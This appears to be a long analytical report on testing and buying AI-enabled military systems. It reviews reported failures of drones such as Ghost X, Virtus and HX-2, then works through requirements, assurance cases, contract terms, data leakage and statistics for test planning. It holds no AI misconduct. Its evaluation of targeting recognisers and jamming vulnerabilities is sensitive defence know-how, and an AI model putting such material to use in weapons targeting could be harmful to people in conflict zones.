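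Users in Ukraine found the faults of an earlier Anduril product, the Ghost drone. The company sent about 40 of them early in the war, and they struggled against Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. An Anduril spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, which is fair. According to the company, electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Still, these were operational losses to an enemy technique that testers can reproduce on a range.

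Anduril redesigned the aircraft as the Ghost X, delivered it to Ukraine in December 2023, and says it later met new standards in US government electronic-warfare tests. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor problem, so AI did not cause it. The company says soldiers flew the aircraft successfully later in the exercise. An Army spokesperson praised its performance in cold, hot and high places, but said units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

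Anduril also claims that a brigade equipped with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. Makers rarely offer a comparison with a baseline, so this one is welcome, but a buyer would need to know what measure of effectiveness the figure is based on and whether the units were otherwise alike.

Anduril acknowledges that early security reviews of NGC2, its new command-and-control platform, found vulnerabilities in the testing environment, and says that engineers corrected them within weeks. Ordinary users would be unlikely to notice such a fault, because a map that an intruder can read or alter looks the same to a commander as a secure one. Testers therefore have to look for these faults deliberately, and the corrected version needs an independent review.

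Anduril has lost little business over these problems. In June 2026 the US Air Force gave it and General Atomics contracts to build the first drone wingmen (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Six other companies are competing to write autonomy software for the programme. This lets the Air Force replace poor software without replacing the aircraft, but it also means that one firm's software must work on another firm's vehicle, which caused trouble for the Navy.

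### Virtus and HX-2

Virtus and HX-2 are loitering munitions, drones that can circle until an operator or their software finds a target, then dive into it. The Jerusalem Post gives Virtus a range of 100 kilometres, a top speed of 250 km/h and AI in its guidance system. Virtus hit nothing in four attempts during trials with British and German forces in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by DroneXL (2026).

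Two of those attempts took place at a British Army exercise in Kenya, in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports that Stark brought four drones and launched two, and that both missed "considerably". One battery also caught fire, a hardware fault that occurred either in mid-air or on impact, depending on the account. Nobody has publicly explained the misses, so people outside the trials can't tell whether the AI guidance contributed.

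Stark called the trials experimental and said in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* that it had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. This does not contradict the reports, because a drone can complete a flight without striking a target. The company added that the version used in Ukraine works differently, with a reconnaissance drone to find the target and a separate munition to hit it. Any success Virtus has had in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that the version Germany was testing works.

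In December Carsten Breuer, the most senior officer in the German armed forces, cited hit probabilities above 90% from tests at the Altmark training centre. A drone that hits half the time would miss four targets in a row about once in 16 such trials, so the October result alone did not prove Virtus hopeless. But a drone that hits 90% of the time would do this only once in 10,000 trials. Either Stark had greatly improved the drone in two months, or the December tests were much easier. How far to trust the December figure also depends on the number of shots. It takes 29 hits without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that a hit rate exceeds 90%.

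Helsing's HX-2, by contrast, did much worse at the front than in trials. It completed its demonstration in Kenya, and Helsing reports hit rates at or close to 100% from trials there, in Germany and in Britain. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) summarises a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg obtained. According to the presentation, Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, had trouble launching the HX-2 and found promised AI features missing. Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone* adds that only about 25% of launches succeeded, that the launcher had mechanical problems, and that jamming cut operators' links. The ministry responded that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the slides.

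A second document, which Ukraine submitted to the German ministry, recorded five hits in 14 attempts, or 36%. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises an investigation by the German newspaper, lists unstable video, limited target acquisition, and touch controls so rigid that operators had to perform risky manoeuvres, and says Russian air defences were mostly not responsible. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% to Russian jamming. Both explanations could be partly right, since jamming can make video unstable.

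Helsing rejected the claim of frequent launch failures and said it did not know of the presentation. It also argued that only a low double-digit number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable statistics. This objection has some merit, because five hits in 14 are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%, but so few hits are still not compatible with the results from the ranges. If the drone's true hit rate at the front were 90% and each attempt were independent, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would be roughly one in a million.

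The meaning of the 25% and 36% figures depends on what the testers counted. If the 14 attempts left out failed launches, and both figures were typical, only about one in eleven drones placed on the launcher would hit a target. If the 14 included failed launches, the two figures must come from different sets of attempts, because the share of drones that hit a target cannot exceed the share that take off.

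The missing AI may have done as much damage as any mistake it could have made. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some drones lacked terminal guidance, midcourse navigation and visual target acquisition. Terminal guidance steers a drone in its last seconds, so a drone without it can be wasted if jamming cuts the operator's link. If the drones that did so well on the ranges had these parts, the range results were for a different product from the one some soldiers received.

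The Ukrainian flights were operational use, because the drones were sent against real targets, though Helsing described them as front-line testing. Helsing (2026) also disputed that Ukraine had lost interest. It said that more than six units had asked for the HX-2, that the unit which had tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for front-line use. Demand from soldiers is some evidence that the drone works, since they have little reason to ask for a weapon that doesn't, but they may also want a mediocre drone if they would otherwise have too few.

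Germany bought both weapons anyway. In February 2026 it awarded each company an initial contract of €269 million, and parliament's budget committee capped purchases at €1 billion per maker, according to Sacra, an investment research site. As an unusual safeguard, parliament allowed orders for series production only after a drone passes qualification. Until then, firm orders cover only the munitions needed for testing, as Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) explains. Virtus passed the live-warhead phase, against hard targets, at the end of August, and HX-2 passed it in mid-November.

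Firing live warheads tests the fuse and the explosive as well as the aim. It does not by itself test the touch controls or the video link under Russian jamming, which were among the weaknesses reported from Ukraine, so whether the qualification would catch those problems depends largely on its other tests. Other buyers have moved faster. In early December, hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported that a Danish regiment had become the first unit in its country's forces to finish operator training on Virtus.

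### What broke, and who found it

AI proper, meaning a model that perceived or decided wrongly, accounts for few of these failures as far as anyone has explained them.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Reported cause | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice boats idle, May 2025 | Trial | Software fault | Unclear |
| GARC capsizes towboat, June 2025 | Trial | Mistaken command; no way to take control | Probably not |
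| Drone boats collide, July 2025 | Trial | Software integration and human error | Unclear |
| Altius crashes, November 2025 | Trial | No public explanation | Unknown |
| Ghost X spins, January 2025 | Exercise | Rotor | No |
| NGC2 vulnerabilities | Security review | Security of the testing environment | No |
| Virtus misses, October 2025 | Trial | Battery fire in one case; misses unexplained | Unknown |
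| Ghost flights disrupted, early in the Ukraine war | Operational use | Jamming and navigation | No |
| HX-2 launch failures and misses, 2025 | Operational use | Launcher, lost links, controls, target acquisition, missing AI parts | Possibly in part |

The table may understate AI's share of the failures. Investigators can find a broken rotor in the wreckage, but a model's mistake shows up only in recorded data. A cheap drone may not keep that data, and a company does not have to publish it. HX-2's limited target acquisition is the most likely example of an AI failure, but the camera or the missing software could also be the cause.

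Learning that the AI was not at fault would not help a commander much, because every step from launch to impact lowers the success rate. If a drone launches successfully 90% of the time, keeps its link or manages without one 80% of the time, and hits 90% of the targets it then reaches, it succeeds in about 65% of attempts. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the 90% hit rate, which excludes drones that fail before reaching a target.

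Trials, an exercise or a security review uncovered seven of the nine failures. Testing is meant to find such problems, so a Navy that crashes boats in trials off California should not be judged worse than one that doesn't test. Users found the other two failures, and jamming played a part in both. Jamming is not a publicly reported cause of any of the seven. With so few cases this could be chance, but it is consistent with armed forces and companies running demonstrations without jamming. An ordinary flight can expose a bad rotor, but it won't reveal that a radio link is vulnerable to jamming unless someone jams it.

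Some of these trials led to changes. The Navy's engineers fitted the button after the towboat accident, and German lawmakers made series orders conditional on qualification. But the Pentagon announced its latest Altius purchase on the same day as the failed demonstration. Some of that money was for testing and training, so the decision may have been reasonable, but the timing suggests that the result did not affect it.

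Several people defended Stark to Resilience Media by arguing that companies that never fail are not moving fast enough. One investor, Nicholas Nelson, disagreed and called "fake it till you make it" dangerous in defence. The magazine's Ukrainian military contacts often choose between equipment they know to be about 80% effective and something new that might be better, and they said people can be killed if the new equipment turns out to be worse. Against that 80% baseline, a drone that hits 36% of the time would be sub-standard, although it would beat the 10 to 15% that Anduril reports for many drones early in the war. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different weapons, years and levels of jamming.

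## Step one: state what the system must do, where and how well

A hit rate of 36% is hard to judge without knowing what rate the buyer required and under how much jamming. A written requirement sets both before testing starts. It has to be specific enough that a system could fail it, and sales claims are rarely that specific.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon first funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. The haste got Maven into operational use within six months, but deciding how many misses and false alarms are acceptable takes far less time than building the software.

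### What "95% accurate" could mean

A vendor's claim of "95% accurate vehicle detection" for drone video means little until the vendor says what the figure measures and on which data. Suppose the test data contain 100 military vehicles and 9,900 other objects, such as cars, tractors and sheds. The software could miss all 100 military vehicles, raise 400 false alarms, and still classify 95% of the objects correctly.

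A more favorable interpretation is that the software has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It would then find 95 of the 100 military vehicles but also flag 495 of the other 9,900 objects, so only about 16% of its 590 alerts would be correct. An analyst who spent a minute on each alert would work for nearly ten hours, including more than eight hours on false alarms.

Real detectors also lose precision when targets are rare. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a non-military detector applied to three datasets, in which targets made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the data. Precision averaged 95.5% on the first two and was 18.3% on the third, where the precision formula had predicted 17.7%. The first dataset could not have revealed a problem, because any detector scores 100% precision when all the data are targets.

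The rarity of what a system must detect can even change which product a buyer should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors for AI-generated images and found that a combination of several had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one used alone. If 1% of images were fake, about 57% of the single detector's alerts would be right, against 13% for the combination. This reversed the practical conclusion of the paper's main comparison, which favored the combination.

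A buyer can turn the formula around to find the false-alarm rate that the mission can tolerate. If *q* is the precision the buyer wants, *r* the recall and *p* the share of objects that are targets, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

*f* = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the version for perfect recall, for software that looks for damaged buildings. If 5% of a city's buildings have damage, 90% precision needs a false-alarm rate below 0.58%. Military vehicles at one object in 100 are rarer, so the limits are tighter. With 95% recall they are:

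| Share of alerts that are right | Highest false-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,900 other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 495 |
| 50% | 0.96% | 95 |
| 80% | 0.24% | 24 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 11 |

A unit that wants four alerts in five to be right therefore needs a false-alarm rate about 20 times lower than the vendor's.

### Rewriting the claim

A requirement that the software could fail to meet might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real buyer would take them from the mission and from measurements.

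| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark military trucks and armoured vehicles in live video from one named drone camera, for an analyst who checks every alert |
| Operating conditions | Farmland and villages in daylight, without snow, from a height of 1,000 to 3,000 metres; about one object in 100 is a military vehicle; the enemy uses netting and decoys |
| Misses | Find at least 95% of military vehicles overall and at least 90% of each listed type |
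| False alarms | Flag at most 0.24% of other objects overall and at most 1% of ambulances |
| Baseline | Do better on both counts than trained analysts, who found 88% of the vehicles in the same video at normal working speed and wrongly flagged 0.3% of other objects |
| Outside these conditions | Within five seconds, stop raising alerts, tell the analyst why, and keep recording |

The task names a result and a user but not a technique. The US Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing treats AI as a design choice that should not be a requirement, so the buyer can accept simpler software if it does the job. The guidebook refers to a requirements process that the Pentagon replaced in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers. This advice does not depend on the old process.

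Operating conditions need limits because testers cannot try everything. The Department of Defense notes that comprehensive testing of a complex system is feasible only if someone can describe its performance envelope, the range of conditions in which its behaviour is known. Engineers can then estimate what happens between two test points. But machine learning lacks an underlying theory to justify such estimates, and small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. Narrow conditions are therefore easier to test, though they make the product less useful. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, validation and verification), a set of proposed practices for governments, calls for new tests before each move to a different operational environment.

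Misses and false alarms need separate limits because they do different harm, and some specific errors need their own limits. The 1% limit for ambulances is looser than the overall limit, even though mistaking an ambulance for a military truck is among the worst errors the software could make. One reason is that the two look alike. Another is that a stricter limit takes much more testing to prove. Testers would need about 300 ambulances with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Under the guidebook, testers should check whether a test is affordable as well as possible in principle. If the buyer can't accept the looser limit, the analyst's check has to catch the remaining errors.

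Rare targets also complicate the choice of test data. A sample of 10,000 objects that mirrors the field would contain 100 military vehicles, perhaps two of them of an unusual type. According to the guidebook, representative data can be counterproductive if success depends on very rare events. Testers can instead measure recall on video with many military vehicles and the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, then calculate the precision to expect in the field.

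British guidance requires AI to do at least as well as the people it replaces, but that baseline is hard to specify. The American guidebook warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the best analyst or the average one, at their peak or on a normal day. Measuring the analysts first, under stated conditions, and writing their results into the requirement as fixed numbers would keep the human standard and remove most of the ambiguity.

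Someone also has to decide what the system should do when it leaves its operating conditions. Under the US Department of Defense manual on operational testing, testers should support functions that alert the user, disengage the system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. One such design, a runtime monitor, switches from a capable but unpredictable model to a simpler component if the model misbehaves. Testers must then also check the monitor, the simpler component and the connections between them. The safe response depends on the system. A recogniser can stop producing output without hurting anyone, but the Navy's drone boats endangered other vessels when they idled.

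### An assurance case for the recogniser

Good test results show that a system meets its requirement only if the test resembled the mission. In an assurance case, the argument must establish that resemblance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim name the exact versions, tasks, operating conditions and acceptable risks. The recogniser's main claim could be that version 4.2, using the named camera in the stated conditions, finds at least 95% of military vehicles and flags at most 0.24% of other objects.

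The evidence, again invented, is a test on video that the vendor had never seen, recorded at three army exercises. Version 4.2 found 1,930 of 2,000 military vehicles (96.5%) and flagged 180 of 100,000 other objects (0.18%). The argument is that these error rates should carry over to the planned missions because the video came from the same camera, at the same heights, in the same light and over the same kind of land.

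The test traffic is the weakest part of the evidence. The exercises took place on army ranges, where tractors are scarce. If tractors made up a tenth of the objects around real villages and the software flagged 5% of them, the overall false-alarm rate would rise to about 0.66%, well over the limit, and precision would fall from 84% to about 60%, even though every test result would still be correct. The buyer could have testers film farm traffic and repeat the test, or could restrict the claim to places without tractors, which would make the recogniser much less useful to the unit.

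More exercises on the same ranges would not help, because they would all share this gap. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure. The evidence for the Air Force's missile recogniser had a similar gap in 2021, when good results from one sensor at one angle did not carry over to another. Test results are an even poorer guide to how agents will behave in service.

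### Two schemes for judging readiness

Kapusta and colleagues build a three-phase process around assurance cases. In the first phase, developers describe the mission and the system, write the claims, and decide what evidence will count and how reviewers will accept it. In the second, they assess the system, fix the problems they find and reassess it until the people responsible accept the main claim, which is that the system, within its defined scope, will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The third phase, when the system is in service, includes monitoring it, controlling its versions, and reassessing it at regular intervals and after major changes.

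The process does not set error limits, prescribe test methods or assign roles. A developer could follow every step and still get the vendor's 5% false-alarm rate accepted if no reviewer worked out what that rate meant for precision.

A different problem prompted the second scheme. Armed forces often rate new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in operation). A prototype can reach level 7 with a demonstration in an operational environment, but success in summer reveals little about winter. The scale also leaves out the quality of the training data and the operators' trust. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, therefore propose five criteria that work as gates:

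- Alignment: the system stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests in varied and hostile conditions support trust in the system.
- Governance: someone oversees the system, controls its versions and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data suit the mission.
- Human readiness: operators have the training and procedures to use the system well.

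Data readiness is probably the most useful addition. A drone's recogniser trained only on summer images would get a low rating for winter, and the same check could have flagged Maven's desert imagery before anyone relied on the software over snow. Alignment and human readiness depend more on judgement, as Browne and Bailey acknowledge. They do not set the passing marks, and they would let forces deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent. Almost every need is urgent in wartime, so this exception could apply often, though the shortfall would at least be on record.

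Neither publication reports a trial, so there is no evidence yet that either scheme would stop a weak system. Kapusta and colleagues write that their process needs more detail before practical use, while Browne and Bailey cite existing tools to argue that theirs is feasible and suggest pilot programmes. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, offers programme managers and users an assurance toolkit, which it says is under continuous development. The two schemes could be combined, with the five criteria as a checklist of claims and the assurance process linking each claim to evidence, but the numbers would still have to come from the requirement.

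Buyers may also come across other AI readiness scales, which have between five and nine levels and are hard to compare directly. *RAIL* (2026) merges three of them into one, which a person or a language model uses to rate a project from a written description. This should make ratings more consistent, but a description can make a project look more ready than it is.

### What the contract must secure

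A vendor has little reason to meet a requirement that is not in the contract, and testers can't check it without the right access, so testers should help write the contract terms. But GAO found that Pentagon policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely omit leading practices such as involving testers early.

GAO examined 13 cases of AI purchasing at four agencies, too few to represent the whole government. But officials at all five agencies where it held interviews had trouble with requirements, data rights and testing. Their experience and the Pentagon's guidance suggest what a contract should secure.

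Testers need access to the system's workings. The Pentagon's manual says contracts should give them access to the trained model, its training and validation data, the training method and the developer's computing environment, in enough detail to check the developer's results. The guidebook also calls for instruments that record how the software reached a decision, because a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason may not do so again in other conditions. Such access is hard to add later. The US disaster agency FEMA met a deadline by using an existing contract for an AI planning tool, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

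Data rights determine what the buyer may do with the model, its training data and its output. FEMA could not share another tool's assessments of storm and flood damage with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights at the start. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. Vendors have a fair interest in protecting what they have built, so the guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of openness, which lets a buyer compare the price of openness with the testing it would save.

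A system can also be too expensive. The Army rejected one proposal to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

The contract also needs to address model changes, because an assurance case for version 4.2 does not cover version 4.3. It should require the vendor to announce each change before installing it, describe any new training data, keep the old version available and allow time for new tests. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced an imaginary AI project and an ordinary software project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. It found that official guidance was weak or missing on training data, tracing models, when to retrain, and what to do if performance drifts. Supplementary documents fill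 some of the gaps, but programme offices have to find and interpret them. The study examined only documents, so it does not show how often these gaps cause real projects to go wrong.

Finally, testers need the freedom to publish their results within government, including the failures. Otherwise a second agency may buy a product that the first has already found inadequate. Staff also need to record what they learn, which they often don't do. FEMA's staff found that the damage-assessment model was poor at telling types of dwelling apart, but they did not document this, and the agency kept the vendor for another year. None of the four agencies, which include the Department of Defense, required officials to collect such lessons. In April 2026 GAO recommended that they do so and submit the lessons to a shared government repository, and all four agreed.

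## Step two: measure the error rate on independent data

Once a buyer has a written requirement and a contract that gives testers access, the testers can measure how often the system is wrong. They collect data the developer has not seen, label it, check it for leakage from the training data, decide how they will analyse the results, and only then run the system. Most of the work comes before the run, because a mistake at that stage can make a weak system look good without leaving any sign in the score.

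### Collecting and labelling test data

Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their own data for testing, according to the US Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing. A test on these data shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but it shows little about how the model will perform in new places or with new sensors. For operational tests, the department therefore requires an independent test set that shares no instance with the developer's data. Testers hold this set and keep it from the developer.

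Testers can be sure that test video is independent if they record it after the developer has delivered the version under test, because the developer cannot have trained that version on it. New video can still be too similar to the training video if it shows the same vehicles on the same range.

Labels need as much care as the video. Two people can label each image separately, with a third to settle disagreements. At an exercise, satellite trackers on the vehicles are better, because they reveal vehicles that every labeller missed. These omissions matter because the requirement in the last section allows the recogniser to flag at most 0.24% of other objects, or about 24 in 9,900. If the labellers overlook 20 trucks under trees and the recogniser finds them, those 20 correct alerts count as false alarms and use up most of the allowance.

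CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists a tool, RealLabel, that uses a model's output to find probable labelling errors. This saves time, but a person should check each suggestion against the original evidence, because correcting labels to match a model's output tends to hide that model's mistakes.

### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage occurs when the training data includes the test data or something very close to it. Developers can easily cause it by accident when they use video. A drone that circles a farm for ten minutes at 30 frames a second records 18,000 frames, each almost identical to the next. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The model can then score well by memorising the farm. No frame is in both sets, so this split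 would satisfy a literal reading of the Pentagon's rule against shared instances.

Patil, Jain and Krishnan measured the effect in *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), using VisDrone, a public collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. They scored a small detector from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. With a random split, it scored 38.0 on the validation images, which developers use to judge progress, but 29.1 on a separate test set. When they kept related images on the same side of the split, the scores were 30.6 and 29.2. The detector's test score barely changed, but the gap between the two scores fell from 8.9 points to 1.4, so the validation score gave developers a more accurate estimate of the detector's performance.

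Keeping related images together when splitting the data does not always eliminate the difference between validation and test scores. On photographs of wheat fields, the same method gave a validation score of 70.0 and a test score of 62.5. The test photographs came from Asian sites that were missing from the other data, and no way of splitting that data could have made up for their absence.

Radio sensors that identify drones by their signals have the same problem. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, examined a public dataset with only four recordings of each of two drone models, cut into many short segments. A classifier told the two models apart with a score of 0.74 (out of 1) when segments of the same recording could appear in both the training and test data. When whole recordings were held out for testing, the score fell to 0.46, about the same as guessing.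 The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the recordings, each of which has its own background of Wi-Fi and other interference. Shulman's interval for the lower score, 0.44 to 0.47, is probably much too narrow, because it treats the segments as independent when they come from eight recordings.

Shulman also works out when this is likely to happen. In the model, each segment is the sum of a signal from the drone, a fingerprint of the recording, and noise. With *R* recordings of each of two drone types and *d* measured features, a simple linear rule can usually sort the recordings correctly by fingerprint alone if 2*R* is less than about *d*. That rule is worthless on a new recording because the fingerprints are unrelated to the drones. In a simulation with 20 features and eight recordings per type, the best achievable accuracy on new recordings was about 65%. When the fingerprints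 were strong, the leaky test gave 100% and the test on new recordings gave about 50%. Testers need more recordings, since cutting the same ones into more segments would not have helped.

The inflation is often smaller. *EchoHawk* (2026) reports that an acoustic drone detector, at a 5% false-alarm rate, detected 93.7% of drones when the training and test data shared recording sessions, but 87.5% when they didn't. According to Shulman's analysis, leakage distorts results most when the real task is hard and the recordings are easy to tell apart.

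A model can also learn to identify targets from the background. More than half of studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network that correctly identified 99.1% of its test images. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network, it still got 73.3% right, although guessing would give 10%.

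On the newer ATRNet-STAR images, which show 40 types of civilian vehicle, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-back images of scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new scenes. Removing the background, which had helped the network in familiar scenes, raised its score on new scenes to 30.8%.

### Checking for leaks

The easiest check is to compare lists of the flights, dates, places and vehicles in the training and test sets. If those records are missing or unreliable, testers can compare the images. Patil and colleagues used a general-purpose vision model to turn each image into a list of numbers, and counted a validation image as a near-duplicate if its similarity to any training image exceeded 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Their way of splitting the data removed 98.5% of the leakage they measured.

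*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes checking a split by deliberately leaking data into it. Testers add 10% and then 20% leakage and retrain the model each time. On a clean split the score should jump. If it rises by 5% or less, the split was probably leaking already. The 5% threshold comes from one set of driving images, so it may not suit drone video. Shaya's test with blanked-out vehicles requires two extra training runs and detects reliance on scenery, which the other checks can miss.

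All these checks except new recordings need access to the training data or to records of it. A buyer whose contract does not provide that access has to rely on new recordings from new places.

Test data also lose their independence with repeated use. If a vendor submits 20 versions that are all really 90% accurate, and testers score them on the same 500 images, the highest score will be about 92.5% on average by luck, assuming the versions make independent errors. Testers can limit this effect by adding fresh data for each round and telling the vendor only whether the version passed.

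### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the run, testers should write down the alert threshold, what counts as finding a target, which subgroups they will report, which data they may exclude, how many trials they will run, and the pass mark. Otherwise they can reach almost any result by making choices that look reasonable. Suppose a recogniser is required to have 95% recall, and it finds 95 of 100 vehicles on each of eight dry flights and 70 of 100 on each of two rainy ones. Its recall is 90%, so it fails. If someone decides afterwards that the rainy flights were "unrepresentative" and excludes them, its recall becomes 95% and it passes.

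If testers check 20 subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one looks bad by luck is 64%. A vendor can use this to dismiss a real weakness as a fluke, and a critic can use a chance result to condemn a sound system. Naming the subgroups before the test makes both harder. Testers should still take an unexpected weakness seriously, but confirm it on new data.

### What an average hides

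In the last section's invented test, version 4.2 of the recogniser found 1,930 of 2,000 military vehicles, or 96.5%, against a requirement of 95% overall and 90% for each type. The same result could break down like this:

| Vehicle type | In the test | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 1,100 | 1,078 | 98% | 97–99% |
| Tracked armour | 700 | 686 | 98% | 97–99% |
| Wheeled armour | 160 | 144 | 90% | 84–94% |
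| Mobile air defence | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40–69% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,930 | 96.5% | 96–97% |

The recogniser misses nearly half of the vehicles most dangerous to aircraft, and these misses barely affect the average because there are so few such vehicles. Its measured recall on wheeled armour is exactly 90%, but 160 vehicles are too few to show that its true recall is that high.

Shaya found a real example in a network trained on radar images of 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and 10 other types at only one of them. When the two angles were 30 degrees apart, the network correctly identified 81% of the second-angle images of the 30 types, but only 29% of those of the 10. If all types were equally common, its overall accuracy would be about 68%. It labeled most images of the 10 types as one of the other 30, so a user would see plausible identifications and no sign of the gap in the training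 data. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst when that angle is too far from the nearest training angle for a candidate vehicle.

Testers should report results by terrain, weather, sensor and target type, and by combinations of these where they have enough data. The number of examples per combination falls quickly as categories are combined. For example, four terrains, three kinds of weather, two sensors and five target types make 120 combinations, so 2,000 vehicles spread evenly over them would leave about 17 in each.

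### How many trials are enough

If a system succeeds with probability *R* in each trial, it succeeds in *n* trials in a row with probability *R*ⁿ. Testers who see *n* successes and no failures can therefore claim a reliability of at least *R*, with confidence *C*, once *R*ⁿ has fallen to 1 − *C*. The number of trials they need is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

| Required reliability | Trials without failure, 90% confidence | Trials without failure, 95% confidence |
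|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as much testing. With live munitions, testing to the level in the second row is already expensive, and testing to the level in the third is usually impractical.

The formula protects the buyer more than the vendor. A system that succeeds 95% of the time exceeds the 90% requirement but would still fail at least once in 22 trials about two times in three. Testers can instead plan for 38 trials and allow one failure, which gives the buyer the same 90% confidence. They must choose the plan before testing starts. A system with exactly 90% reliability passes the 22-trial test about one time in ten, but given seven attempts it would pass at least once about half the time. A vendor who has fixed a fault should get another test, but the report should include the earlier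 failures.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions resemble those of use. These assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. Twenty-two flights on one dry afternoon, with the same drone and the same target, are closer to one trial than to 22 independent ones. Flights without jamming don't measure reliability under jamming, even if all 2,302 are flawless.

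### What 60 and 84 out of 100 can settle

Most systems do fail sometimes, so testers need a range for the true success rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For a score *p* on *n* images, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose that Maven's 60% and the soldiers' 84% each came from 100 images, a hypothetical number. The intervals would then be about 50 to 69% for Maven and 76 to 90% for the soldiers.

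These intervals are far apart, so 100 independent images would be enough to show that the soldiers did better than Maven on images of that kind. That sample would be too small to show whether Maven met a requirement of 65%. It also couldn't show how well either would do over different terrain, because an interval accounts only for chance variation in which images are drawn from one source.

The images may also not be independent. If the 100 came from five flights, 20 from each, and the software's results on images from the same flight had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 15 independent images. (With *m* images per flight and correlation *ρ*, testers divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which is 6.7 here.) Maven's interval would widen to about 36 to 80%, and the soldiers', on the same assumption, to 59 to 95%. The intervals would overlap, and the evidence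 that soldiers did better would be much weaker.

### Testing calibration

A full calibration test covers every level of stated confidence, as in this invented example with 1,000 alerts:

| Stated confidence (average) | Alerts | Right | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 42–62% |
| 65% | 100 | 61 | 61% | 51–70% |
| 75% | 200 | 142 | 71% | 64–77% |
| 85% | 200 | 146 | 73% | 66–79% |
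| 95% | 400 | 312 | 78% | 74–82% |

In the first three rows, the stated confidence lies within the interval, so the small shortfalls could be due to chance. The last two rows show clear overconfidence. An operator who acts without checking whenever the screen shows 95% will be wrong more than one time in five, rather than the one in 20 that the figure implies. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of alerts, is 10.7 points. The table is more useful to a commander because it shows that the errors are largest where people are most likely to trust the system.

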